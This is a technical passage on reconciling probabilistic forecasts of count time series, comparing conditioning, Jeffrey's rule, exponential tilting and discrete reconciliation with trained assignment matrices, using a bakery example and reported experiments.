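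*Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* provides the most direct evidence for hierarchies. It compares reconciliation based on normal distributions with a method designed for counts. All the monthly series stay below 30. A series is *intermittent* here if sales or cases are more than 1.32 months apart on average. The last column shows the count method's improvement in ranked probability score, again as a share of the average of the two scores.

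| Monthly data | Series | Intermittent | Advantage of the count method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car part sales | 219 | 94% | 51% |
| Syphilis cases in the United States | 53 | 47% | 42% |
| Hospital patients | 135 | 0% | 0% |

The two methods perform equally well on the hospital series even though the counts never reach 30, so a minimum of 100 is sufficient but far from necessary. The hospital series have nearly symmetric forecast distributions, which a normal distribution fits well, while the car parts series have many months without sales and strongly skewed forecasts. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of integer values from that of skewness, because the count method used negative binomial distributions, which can be skewed.

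The continuous theory can be unreliable for parts of a hierarchy even when the total is large. For the car parts, the count method's advantage was 43% for monthly data and 114% for annual data, although the annual counts are sums of the monthly ones. A forecaster should therefore check the smallest series as well as the largest.

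## Reweighting the bottom-up distribution of counts

Projection fails for counts because it moves outcomes to non-integer values. Conditioning doesn't move outcomes, so the bakery's forecast gives probability only to whole numbers of cakes. Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu use conditioning to reconcile count forecasts in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*.

### Multiplying and rescaling

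The method works as follows.

1. Form the bottom-up distribution by multiplying the bottom forecasts together and attaching its sums to each combination of bottom values.
2. Multiply the probability of each coherent point by the probability that the upper base forecast gives to its total.
3. Divide the products by their sum, so that they total one.

If $\hat{p}_B$ is the joint base forecast of the bottom series and $\hat{p}_U$ that of the upper series, the reconciled distribution is

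$$
\tilde{p}(b) = \frac{\hat{p}_B(b)\, \hat{p}_U(Ab)}{\sum_x \hat{p}_B(x)\, \hat{p}_U(Ax)} .
$$

For the cake forecasts from the previous section, the steps give the following probabilities.

| Point | Bottom-up | Forecast of its total | Product | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
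| (1, 1, 2) | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.250 |

The probability of a week without orders is now 0.417, between the 0.25 implied by the cake forecasts and the 0.5 in the forecast of the total. OLS gave 0.125, which is below both.

The products sum to 0.30, the probability that independent draws from the three base forecasts add up. Because this probability is positive, the elementary definition of conditional probability applies and the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox doesn't arise. Multiplying the discrepancy by a function that is never zero could change the answer for flour, but not for cakes, because the same four points still have zero discrepancy and the same probabilities.

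A point with probability zero in either forecast keeps probability zero, whatever probability the other forecast gives it. This matters for forecasts that repeat past frequencies, since they give probability zero to any count that has not yet occurred. In *fable.intermittent*, Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) include such a forecast among the standard benchmarks for series with many zeros. Suppose the bakery's short record contains no week with exactly one cake order, and the forecast of the total gives probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 to zero, one and two orders. The reconciled forecast then gives 0.6 to no orders and 0.4 to one of each kind, which implies that the two kinds of cake always sell together.

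If no coherent point has positive probability under both forecasts, the formula divides zero by zero and the result is undefined. This happens if the baker is certain of an order for each kind but the forecast of the total rules out two orders. Poisson and negative binomial forecasts avoid the problem by giving every count some probability. But when the two forecasts being combined conflict strongly, the result depends on their far tails, which can hardly be checked against past data.

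### The forecast of the total as evidence

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu justify the multiplication with *virtual evidence*, a rule that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 1988 for updating on an uncertain observation. The rule treats the forecast of the total like a report from a noisy instrument. It weights each possible total by how likely the instrument would be to produce this report if that total were the true one. Only the ratios between these likelihoods matter, here 5 : 2 : 3. A forecast that gave equal probability to 0, 1 and 2 orders would leave the bottom-up distribution unchanged.

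Whether a forecast is virtual evidence is debatable. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, give the example of someone who times a falling ball and records 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This could mean that the stopwatch showed 0.5 and has errors of that size, in which case virtual evidence applies. It could also mean that the true time has a distribution centred on 0.5 with that spread, and then *Jeffrey's rule* applies. This rule gives the uncertain quantity exactly the stated distribution and leaves all probabilities conditional on that quantity unchanged.

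For the cakes, Jeffrey's rule sets the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 total orders to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It divides the 0.2 equally between the two kinds, as in the bottom-up distribution, so the four coherent points get 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. This is a probabilistic version of top-down forecasting, because the forecast of the total replaces the one implied by the cake forecasts.

Munk and colleagues recommend Jeffrey's rule when the evidence is a distribution for the quantity, and virtual evidence when it is a set of likelihoods. A base forecast is a distribution for the total, so their recommendation would be Jeffrey's rule. However, Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu cite Munk and colleagues for the virtual-evidence formula.

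Jeffrey's rule differs from conditioning in that it divides the forecast of the total by the bottom-up distribution of the total before multiplying. For normal forecasts, *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling* (2023) derives a formula with this division. In the muffin example, this formula gives the total a mean of 12 and a variance of 4, the same as in its base forecast, and raises the muffin means to 5.5 and 6.5. Conditioning gave the total a mean of 10 and a variance of 4/3.

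Jeffrey's rule is suitable if the model for the total already takes account of all the information in the bottom models, and virtual evidence is suitable if the total's model uses entirely separate information. Real forecasts usually fall between these cases, since the models are fitted to overlapping data. In hierarchies with several upper series, virtual evidence has a practical advantage because the forecaster can multiply by the upper forecasts in any order and skip any that are missing. With Jeffrey's rule, matching one upper forecast can undo the match with another.

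### What independence does to the answer

Virtual evidence treats the upper forecasts as independent of the bottom forecasts and of each other. Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu also treat the bottom forecasts as independent of one another, although their method doesn't require this.

Dependence between the bottom series can affect the result considerably. Suppose each kind of cake still has an even chance of an order, but both kinds tend to sell in the same weeks, so that the points $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$ each have probability 0.4 and the other two each have 0.1. Multiplying and rescaling then gives a probability of 0.556 for a week without orders, instead of 0.417. A *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, can be used to build such a forecast. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) fits a Poisson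 or negative binomial distribution to each of two series and joins them with a Plackett copula, whose single parameter sets the strength of the dependence.

Treating the forecast of the total as separate evidence can make the result worse even when every forecast is correct. Suppose cake orders behave like two fair coin tosses, and the forecast of the total correctly gives zero, one and two orders probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The method changes these to 0.167, 0.667 and 0.167. It treats the bottom-up forecast and the forecast of the total as independent evidence that one order is likely, and so understates the randomness of the orders themselves, which no forecast can reduce.

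The effect grows with the number of upper series. If a second upper forecast is identical to the first (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), multiplying by both raises the probability of no orders to 0.595, which is higher than in either original forecast. A monthly series with totals over 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months has 16 upper forecasts for each year, all computed from the same history. Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu found that their prediction intervals were sometimes too short and suggested modelling the correlation between the base forecasts.

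### When the variance rises

With normal forecasts, conditioning never increases the variance of any series. For a single total whose forecast is independent of the bottom forecasts, the reconciled variance is

$$
\frac{v_B\, v_U}{v_B + v_U},
$$

where $v_B$ is the variance of the bottom-up total and $v_U$ that of its base forecast. The result is smaller than both. For the cakes, $v_B = 0.50$ and $v_U = 0.76$, so the formula gives 0.30. The actual variance after conditioning is 0.64, which is higher than the bottom-up variance. The forecast of the total favours 0 and 2 orders over 1, so multiplying by it moves probability from the middle to the ends.

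The reweighting also gives the two kinds of cake a positive correlation of 0.31. Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu write that virtual evidence induces negative correlation, as MinT did for the muffins. That is true of their example with Poisson forecasts (means 2 and 4 for the bottom series and 9 for the total), but not of the cakes, whose numbers come from the same paper.

Zambon and colleagues give two examples in which the bottom variances increase. In one, each bottom series is 0 or 1, and the forecast of the total gives 2 a probability of 0.7, although the bottom forecasts imply that 2 is unlikely. The other uses independent Poisson forecasts.

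| Forecasts | Series | Mean before | Mean after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $Y_1$ | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 | $Y_2$ | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0 or 1 | $Y_3$ | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Poisson | $Y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Poisson | $Y_2$ | 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| Poisson | $Y_3$ | 6.0 | 2.53 | 6.0 | 1.41 |

They explain the increase by the probability $c$ that the base forecasts are coherent, which is 0.17 in the first example and 0.03 in the second. For a bottom series $Y_j$, they prove that

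$$
\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{Y}_j) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{Y}_j) - (1-c)\,V - c(1-c)(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2}{c} .
$$

Here $V$ and $\mu_0$ are the variance and mean of $\hat{Y}_j$ among the incoherent outcomes, and $\mu_1$ is its mean among the coherent ones. The formula follows from splitting the base variance into the parts within and between the two groups. According to Zambon and colleagues, a small $c$ can lead to a large variance after reconciliation.

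A small $c$ alone does not make the bottom variances rise. In the reverse of the Poisson example, the bottom means are 2.31 and 3.69, which sum to 6, and the base mean of the total is 1.3. The probability of coherence is still 0.03 and the reconciled distribution is the same, but the bottom variances now fall, from 2.31 and 3.69 to 0.81 and 1.13. The direction depends on whether the base mean of the total is above or below the sum of the bottom means. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so changing the bottom means tends to move the bottom variances in the same direction.

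Widening the forecasts is a sensible response when the base forecasts conflict, but conditioning never widens normal forecasts and doesn't reliably widen count forecasts. It widens the bottom forecasts in the original Poisson example and narrows them in the reversed one, although the conflict is equally strong in both.

### Means that fall below both forecasts

When two forecasts of a single total are normal and independent, the reconciled mean always lies between the bottom-up mean and the base mean. Zambon and colleagues call this the *combination effect*. With counts, the reconciled mean can be lower than both, which they call the *concordant-shift effect*. Count forecasts often have a long upper tail, and multiplying two such distributions shortens the tail and lowers the mean.

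For Poisson forecasts we can work out the size of the shift. If the bottom-up total has mean $\mu$ and its base forecast has mean $\lambda$, multiplying the two distributions gives

$$
\Pr(\tilde{Y}_3 = k) \propto \frac{(\mu\lambda)^k}{(k!)^2} .
$$

For Poisson forecasts with a single total, the reconciled distribution is fairly simple, although Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu describe it as analytically intractable. Its normalising constant is a Bessel function, available in most statistical software, and the total's mean is roughly $\sqrt{\mu\lambda} - \tfrac14$ unless the counts are very small. Given the total, the bottom counts follow a multinomial distribution with probabilities proportional to their base means.

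| Base means of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ | Bottom-up mean $\mu$ | Base mean of total $\lambda$ | Reconciled mean of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 12 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.01 |

The reconciled mean falls below both forecasts when they roughly agree. In the last row they agree exactly, and if both are correct, reconciliation makes the forecast of the total 22% too low. A projection would have left the mean at 1.3. Conditioning therefore doesn't preserve unbiasedness for counts, and the relative bias is largest for the low counts the method is meant to handle.

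Zambon and colleagues looked for these effects in counts of extreme market events. They counted an event whenever the price of insurance against default by one of 29 large European companies exceeded the 90th percentile of its values over the past year. The daily counts for five economic sectors add up to a total. The data cover 3,508 trading days from 2005 to 2018, and each sector had no events on 73% to 81% of those days. The base forecasts were negative binomial. One model, which lets shocks spread between sectors, produced the sector forecasts, and a separate model produced the forecasts for the total.

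After conditioning, the mean of the total was below both forecasts on 96% of days, and the variances of all series fell on 97% of days. The average width of the 90% prediction interval for the total fell from 6.9 to 3.3 events, and its coverage fell from 96% to 91%. Coverage for the sectors was still between 95% and 98%. The base forecasts were therefore too wide, and narrowing them was beneficial on balance in this case. The mean absolute error of the median forecast for the total also fell, from 1.33 to 1.10.

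These forecasts are in-sample, meaning that the models were fitted to the same days they predicted, so the gains could be smaller on new data. The large improvements reported for squared error also call for caution, because Zambon and colleagues calculate the relative improvement for each day and then average over days. Lowering the forecast mean reduces the squared error on every day without an event, and these days dominate the average, so a forecast that is too low can do well on this measure.

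### Tests on monthly counts

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu tested their method on the monthly car part, syphilis and hospital series from the previous section, all of which average less than two months between non-zero counts. The 12 monthly forecasts for each year formed the bottom level of a temporal hierarchy, with 16 totals over longer periods above them.

The researchers fitted an autoregressive model with a negative binomial distribution at every level and forecast one year ahead. Beyond the first step, such models produce only simulated outcomes, so they fitted a negative binomial distribution to these outcomes for their own method and a normal distribution for the main competitor. That competitor had the same mean and variance as MinT with independent errors.

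They used the energy score, the absolute error of the median, the ranked probability score, and an *interval score* that adds the width of a 90% interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. The table shows the average improvement, again as a share of the average of the two scores. On this scale, a score that falls to a third of its former value has improved by 1.

| Score | Car parts: over normal | Car parts: over base | Syphilis: over normal | Syphilis: over base | Hospital: over normal | Hospital: over base |
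|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Absolute error | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Interval score | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

(The text of the paper puts the improvements over the normal method for syphilis between 27% and 42%, but its own table has 20% for the interval score.)

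On the other measures, as on the ranked probability score, reweighting outperformed the normal method for the car parts and syphilis series but not for the hospital series. The normal method's intervals often extended below zero.

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu, like Zambon and colleagues, compute the energy score with exponent $\alpha = 2$. With this exponent, the score depends only on the forecast mean, so it can't show whether the joint distribution has improved. The interval and ranked probability scores measure spread or shape, but only for one series at a time.

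For car parts, the improvement over the base forecasts in ranked probability score grew with the length of the period, from 0.20 for single months to 0.43 for half-years and 0.96 for full years. These series last only about four years on average, so the annual models were fitted to very few observations. Summing the monthly forecasts might have improved the annual forecasts just as much, but the comparison leaves out the bottom-up distribution, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from multiplying by the upper forecasts.

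### Convolution and exponential tilting

Comiskey proposes a method that uses only the mean of the upper forecast. She argues that full reconciliation may needlessly alter bottom forecasts that are already well calibrated, so her method leaves them unchanged.

It first calculates the distribution of the total by *convolution*, treating the bottom series as independent. This gives the bottom-up distribution, which for the cakes has probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. *Exponential tilting* then multiplies the probability $f(k)$ of each total $k$ by $e^{\gamma k}$ and rescales:

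$$
f^*(k) = \frac{e^{\gamma k} f(k)}{\sum_r e^{\gamma r} f(r)} .
$$

The tilt shifts probability towards smaller totals when $\gamma$ is negative and larger totals when it is positive. The method chooses $\gamma$ so that the mean of $f^*$ equals the mean of the upper base forecast. If that mean lies outside the range of the total, no such $\gamma$ exists, and the method leaves the distribution untilted.

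The forecast of total cake orders has mean 0.8, while the bottom-up mean is 1. Tilting with $e^\gamma = 2/3$ lowers the bottom-up mean to 0.8 and gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 for zero, one and two orders. Like conditioning, tilting reweights the bottom-up distribution and keeps the counts as integers. But any other forecast of the total with mean 0.8 would have given the same result, so tilting doesn't use this forecast's probability of 0.5 for a week without orders. The result also always has the upper mean, however precise the two forecasts are.

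Leaving the bottom forecasts unchanged causes a more serious problem, because no coherent joint distribution then has these three marginals. In any coherent distribution, the mean of the total is the sum of the bottom means, but here the bottom means sum to 1 and the tilted total has mean 0.8.

We can fix this by tilting the joint distribution instead, multiplying the probability of each coherent point by $e^{\gamma(y_1 + y_2)}$. The total has the same distribution as before, but the probability of an order for each kind of cake falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the means for the two kinds now sum to the mean of the total. The table compares the result with the other ways of reweighting the same four points.

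| Method | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | Mean of total | Variance of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Conditioning | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Joint tilting | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Joint tilting and Jeffrey's rule both make the smallest change to the bottom-up distribution that meets a constraint on the total. Joint tilting gives the total the required mean, while Jeffrey's rule gives the total its whole base distribution. The size of the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

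Hu and Kang compare this minimal change with conditioning on a known total, using two stores with mean demands of 40 and 60 and management's figure of 85 for the total. If the total is exactly 85, conditioning gives expected demands of 27.5 and 57.5. If 85 is only the expected total, the minimal change gives 28.7 and 56.3. The means are similar, but the minimal change still lets the total vary, which matters to a manager deciding how much stock to hold.

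### Comiskey's experiments with counts

Comiskey compares convolution, with and without tilting, to bottom-up importance sampling (BUIS), which samples from the conditioned distribution. All the base forecasts of counts are Poisson. Multiplying $\lambda^k/k!$ by $e^{\gamma k}$ gives $(\lambda e^\gamma)^k/k!$, so a tilted Poisson distribution is again Poisson. Since a Poisson distribution is determined by its mean, the tilted distribution is identical to the upper base forecast once their means match. The bottom forecasts don't change either, so convolution with tilting returns the original base forecasts.

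The experiments therefore compare conditioning against unreconciled forecasts, at least for each series separately. The energy score also requires joint draws for the whole hierarchy, but Comiskey doesn't explain how she pairs draws of the total with draws of the bottom series. If the mean of the total differs from the sum of the bottom-series means, no pairing can make the draws coherent.

One experiment simulates four low-count series and their total, with 2,000 observations for fitting and 500 for testing. To add noise, Comiskey raises or lowers many of the bottom counts by one, but calculates the total from the original counts. The simulated data therefore don't add up, so a method that forces forecasts to add up has no clear advantage.

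The other experiment uses weekly syphilis cases for US states, regions and the whole country, with 183 weeks for fitting and 26 for testing. Because this hierarchy has three levels, Comiskey tilts either each upper series independently or the levels one after another. The table gives scores relative to BUIS, so values below 1 are better. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome.

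| Data | Method | Ranked probability score, total | Brier score, total | Energy score, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Convolution | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Simulated | With tilting | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Syphilis | Convolution | 5.001 | 0.572 | 3.255 |
| Syphilis | With independent tilting | 1.040 | 1.030 | 0.992 |
| Syphilis | With sequential tilting | 1.040 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

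On the simulated data, both versions had significantly better energy scores than BUIS, but by 1% or less. The tilted version beat BUIS on only 44.8% of the test observations. Plain convolution had a better energy score than the tilted version, so tilting didn't improve the joint forecast.

For syphilis, convolution alone had a ranked probability score five times that of BUIS, while tilting brought it close to 1. The sum of the state forecasts must therefore have been far from the forecast for the whole country. Since tilting leaves the state forecasts as they were, the final forecasts still disagree by that amount. (The Brier score for convolution suggests the opposite conclusion, that it forecast the national total much better than BUIS, and Comiskey doesn't explain the difference.)

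Independent and sequential tilting should give identical results here, because both return each region's own Poisson forecast. The small differences in the table probably come from simulation or from cutting off the distributions at an upper limit.

Joint tilting would have made the forecasts coherent. With independent Poisson forecasts and a single total, it multiplies every bottom mean by the same factor, and so divides the forecast of the total among the bottom series in proportion to their original forecasts. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the top-down method that Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman proposed in 2009.

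Comiskey concludes that tilting matches BUIS on the syphilis data, because the tests found no significant difference in energy scores ($p = 0.73$ and $p = 0.82$). If so, conditioning brought no clear improvement there either, since tilting leaves the base forecast of each series unchanged. But 26 weeks are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

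## Moving probability from incoherent to coherent integer points

Conditioning discards the 70% of base probability that the bakery's cake forecasts assign to impossible combinations. Zhang and colleagues instead move that probability to possible combinations, using past forecasts to learn which ones. They call the method *discrete forecast reconciliation* (DFR).

### The assignment matrix

The complete domain is finite, so we can write a base forecast as a list of $q$ probabilities, $\hat{\pi}$, one for each point. A coherent forecast is a shorter list, $\tilde{\pi}$, with one probability for each of the $r$ coherent points. For the cakes, $q = 12$ and $r = 4$. DFR obtains the second list from the first with an $r \times q$ matrix $A$:

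$$
\tilde{\pi}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{q} a_{kj}\, \hat{\pi}_j , \qquad a_{kj} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_{kj} = 1 \ \text{ for every } j .
$$

The entry $a_{kj}$ is the share of point $j$'s probability that goes to coherent point $k$. Each column of $A$ sums to one, so all of each point's probability goes to coherent points.

OLS and MinT also use a matrix, but theirs multiplies the values of the series and can turn one cake into a third of a cake. $A$ multiplies probabilities, so it can move a third of one point's probability to another point without changing the integer values of either.

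This generalises the push-forward. A deterministic map $\psi$ sends each point to a single coherent point, so its matrix has one 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere. For example, the earlier repair, which applied OLS, rounded the bottom values and summed them, sent $(0,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ to a week without orders, which therefore had probability $0.125 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.30$. When $A$ has fractional entries, the map is random, and a draw that lands on point $j$ moves to coherent point $k$ with probability $a_{kj}$.

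Conditioning divides the probabilities of the coherent points by their sum, which changes from one forecast to the next, so it does not have this form. Suppose one forecaster is certain of $(1,1,2)$ and another gives probability 0.5 each to $(0,0,0)$ and the incoherent $(0,1,0)$. Conditioning makes the second forecast certain of $(0,0,0)$, so the average of the two reconciled forecasts gives each coherent point 0.5. If we average the base forecasts first and then condition, $(1,1,2)$ gets $2/3$ and $(0,0,0)$ gets $1/3$. With a fixed matrix $A$, both orders would give the same result.

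The two approaches also treat zero probabilities differently. In the previous section, a short sales record led to a forecast of the total with probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so conditioning gave probability 0 to a week with exactly one order. A matrix $A$ can move probability to the points with one order from their neighbours. If it splits each incoherent point's probability equally among the nearest coherent points, a week with exactly one order has probability 0.375.

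### Moving only to the nearest points

In the cake example, $A$ has 48 entries, and it has far more for larger domains. To reduce the number, Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from projection and allow each point's probability to move only to the nearest coherent points, as measured by the distance defined earlier. A point that is already coherent keeps all its probability.

The table shows which moves the rule permits for the eight incoherent points, and the shares if we split every tie equally.

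| Base point | Probability | to (0, 0, 0) | to (0, 1, 1) | to (1, 0, 1) | to (1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.125 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.125 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | – |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.125 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.05 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.075 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.075 | – | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
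| (1, 0, 2) | 0.075 | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The table has 22 permitted entries. The shares in each row must sum to one, so 14 of them are free.

Adding the equally split probability to what each coherent point already had gives 0.317 for $(0,0,0)$, 0.233 each for $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$, and 0.217 for $(1,1,2)$. The probability of a week without orders lies between those in the two original forecasts. The mean of the total is 0.9, halfway between the original means of 1.0 and 0.8.

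Equal splitting is only an illustration, and a trained $A$ would usually have different shares.

Because coherent points keep their probability under this rule, reconciliation can never make a coherent combination less likely than it was in the base forecast. Suppose the bakery has only one cake tin and never sells both kinds in the same week. The independent base forecasts give $(1,1,2)$ a probability of 0.075, and no permitted matrix can lower it, even if many past weeks of sales show that the combination doesn't occur.

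### Training by the Brier score

To choose the shares, Zhang and colleagues minimise the *Brier score*. Let $z_k$ be 1 if coherent point $k$ occurred and 0 if it did not. The score of a forecast $\pi$ is

$$
\mathrm{BS}(\pi, z) = \sum_{k} (z_k - \pi_k)^2 .
$$

The score is 0 for a forecast that was certain of the right point and 2 for one that was certain of a wrong point. The forecast with equal splitting scores 0.62 if nobody orders a cake and 0.79 if the only order is for a chocolate cake.

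If the true probabilities are $p_k$, the expected score is

$$
\sum_k (\pi_k - p_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 .
$$

The forecast affects only the first sum, which is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a wrong forecast increases the expected penalty by its squared distance from the true probabilities.

The training procedure resembles the one that Panagiotelis and colleagues used for continuous variables.

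1. Go back over past dates. For each one, fit the base models to the data available at the time and forecast every series.
2. Multiply the forecasts together, as if the series were independent, to get a probability for each point of the complete domain.
3. Record which coherent point then occurred.
4. Find the permitted matrix $A$ with the lowest average Brier score over these dates.
5. Multiply the next base forecast by this matrix.

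Forecasts for different horizons need separate matrices. For $T$ past dates, step 4 minimises

$$
\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{r} \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{q} a_{kj}\, \hat{\pi}_j^{(t)} - z_k^{(t)} \Big)^2 .
$$

The past forecasts and outcomes are known numbers, so each bracket is a linear function of the shares, and the objective, a sum of squares of these functions, is quadratic. The constraints on the shares are linear, which makes the problem a *quadratic program*. It is also convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard software can solve it. Zhang and colleagues chose the Brier score over other strictly proper scores, such as the log score, for this reason.

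A small change in a share moves a small amount of probability, so the score changes smoothly and gradient descent can be used, unlike with rounded projections.

More than one matrix may achieve the lowest score. If every past forecast gave an incoherent point almost no probability, the shares for that point hardly affect the past scores, so the solver's values for them are close to arbitrary.

If the base forecast never changes, training minimizes the average score by setting the reconciled probabilities equal to the past frequencies of the coherent points, provided the nearest-point rule allows it. DFR then reproduces the *empirical distribution*, which assigns each combination its past frequency and needs no base forecasts. DFR can therefore improve on the empirical distribution only if the base forecasts vary in an informative way.

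Biswas, Nespoli and colleagues (2025) report in *BayesReconPy* that DiscreteRecon, an R package for discrete reconciliation, is no longer actively maintained. Their Python package supports reconciling count forecasts by conditioning.

### Bottom-up and top-down as special cases

*Discrete bottom-up* sends each point to the coherent point with the same bottom values. If we list the 12 points in three blocks, one for each value of $Y_3$, and keep the bottom values in the same order within each block, its matrix is

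$$
A = (I_4 \;\; I_4 \;\; I_4),
$$

where $I_4$ is the $4 \times 4$ identity matrix. Multiplying by it adds up the probabilities over the three values of the total. This gives the bottom-up distribution, with 0.25 for each coherent point.

*Discrete top-down* keeps the forecast of the total and divides each total's probability among the coherent points with that total, in proportion to how often each point occurred in the past. Totals of zero and two each correspond to a single coherent point, so those points get the full 0.5 and 0.3. If 40% of the past weeks with one order had a chocolate order and 60% a blueberry one, the 0.2 probability of one order becomes 0.08 for $(0,1,1)$ and 0.12 for $(1,0,1)$. This differs slightly from Jeffrey's rule, which would divide the 0.2 using the bottom forecasts.

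The nearest-point rule allows bottom-up reconciliation but not top-down. Bottom-up changes only the total, which is always one of the shortest ways to make a point coherent. Top-down moves part of the probability of $(0,1,1)$ to $(1,0,1)$, which the rule forbids because $(0,1,1)$ is already coherent. Top-down fails the same test in the continuous theory because it can change a forecast that already adds up.

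Bottom-up is always one of the permitted matrices, so the trained matrix can't have a worse average score than bottom-up on the training data. If the trained matrix does worse on new data, it has either fitted noise or learned a pattern that later changed.

### Chains of three-series hierarchies

The number of shares grows so quickly with the hierarchy that the nearest-point rule soon isn't enough. For four shops that each sell up to four units of a product a day, it still permits 640,000 entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stepwise version, SDFR, which breaks the hierarchy into a chain of hierarchies with three series each. For a week of daily sales, the chain begins as follows:

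- week = Monday + (Tuesday to Sunday)
- Tuesday to Sunday = Tuesday + (Wednesday to Sunday)
- Wednesday to Sunday = Wednesday + (Thursday to Sunday)

The process continues until only Saturday and Sunday remain, which makes six small hierarchies, each with its own trained matrix. The four shops need three small hierarchies, whose matrices have 25,420 permitted entries in total.

The first link combines the weekly model's forecast of the week, the daily model's forecast of Monday, and the bottom-up distribution of Tuesday to Sunday. DFR turns these three forecasts into a coherent joint distribution. The reconciled distribution of Tuesday to Sunday is then the forecast of the total in the second link, and so on down the chain.

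Neighbouring links share a series, and their reconciled forecasts for it usually disagree. Suppose the probability of zero sales from Tuesday to Sunday is 0.40 in the first link and 0.30 in the second. The algorithm averages these to get 0.35, then multiplies the probability of every outcome with zero sales on those days by $0.35/0.40$ in the first link and by $0.35/0.30$ in the second. It treats the other possible counts in the same way. This changes only the probabilities of coherent points, so both links remain coherent.

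The final step joins the links into one distribution for the whole week. It assumes that, once we know the total sales from Tuesday to Sunday, Monday's sales are independent of how that total is divided among the six days. The chain therefore cannot represent some kinds of dependence. For example, if customers who find the shelf empty on Monday come back on Tuesday, a Monday without sales makes a Tuesday sale more likely, even when the total for the remaining days is known.

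The result also depends on the order of the series. Starting the chain with Sunday would change the links, the matrices and the forecast. Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging the results over several random orders.

In *Scalable forecast reconciliation through (un)guided sub-hierarchies*, Petropoulos, Hollyman and Spiliotis also split hierarchies to save computation. They form the smaller hierarchies at random or by clustering, and allow any reconciliation method within each. SDFR is more specialised because each link passes a forecast to the next.

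### Four experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on two simulated and two real hierarchies, comparing the results with the unreconciled base forecasts, discrete bottom-up and top-down, and the empirical distribution. The table gives the average Brier scores of the joint forecasts, multiplied by 100. "Trained" means DFR for the binary simulation and the crime data, and SDFR for the other two.

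| Experiment | Base | Bottom-up | Top-down | Trained | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary simulation | 88.65 | 71.23 | 72.00 | 69.60 | 72.90 |
| Weekly simulation | 99.54 | 97.77 | 99.36 | 97.74 | 99.12 |
| Washington crime | 73.73 | 67.75 | 68.18 | 67.85 | 68.69 |
| M5 sales | 62.74 | 55.87 | 56.02 | 55.63 | 55.64 |

**Binary simulation.** Like the cake example, this hierarchy has two series that are 0 or 1 and their total. Each bottom series is 1 when a hidden variable is positive. The hidden variables depend on their own previous values and receive positively correlated shocks. The base forecasts come from a model for counts with an upper limit, which is not the model that generated the data. Zhang and colleagues trained $A$ on 300 past forecasts, evaluated it on the next 30 and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

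DFR was significantly better than every other method for the hierarchy as a whole. Most of the gain came from the total, where the score fell from 67.07 for the base forecast to 64.57. The two bottom series got slightly but not significantly worse, from 46.52 to 46.78 and from 46.87 to 47.32.

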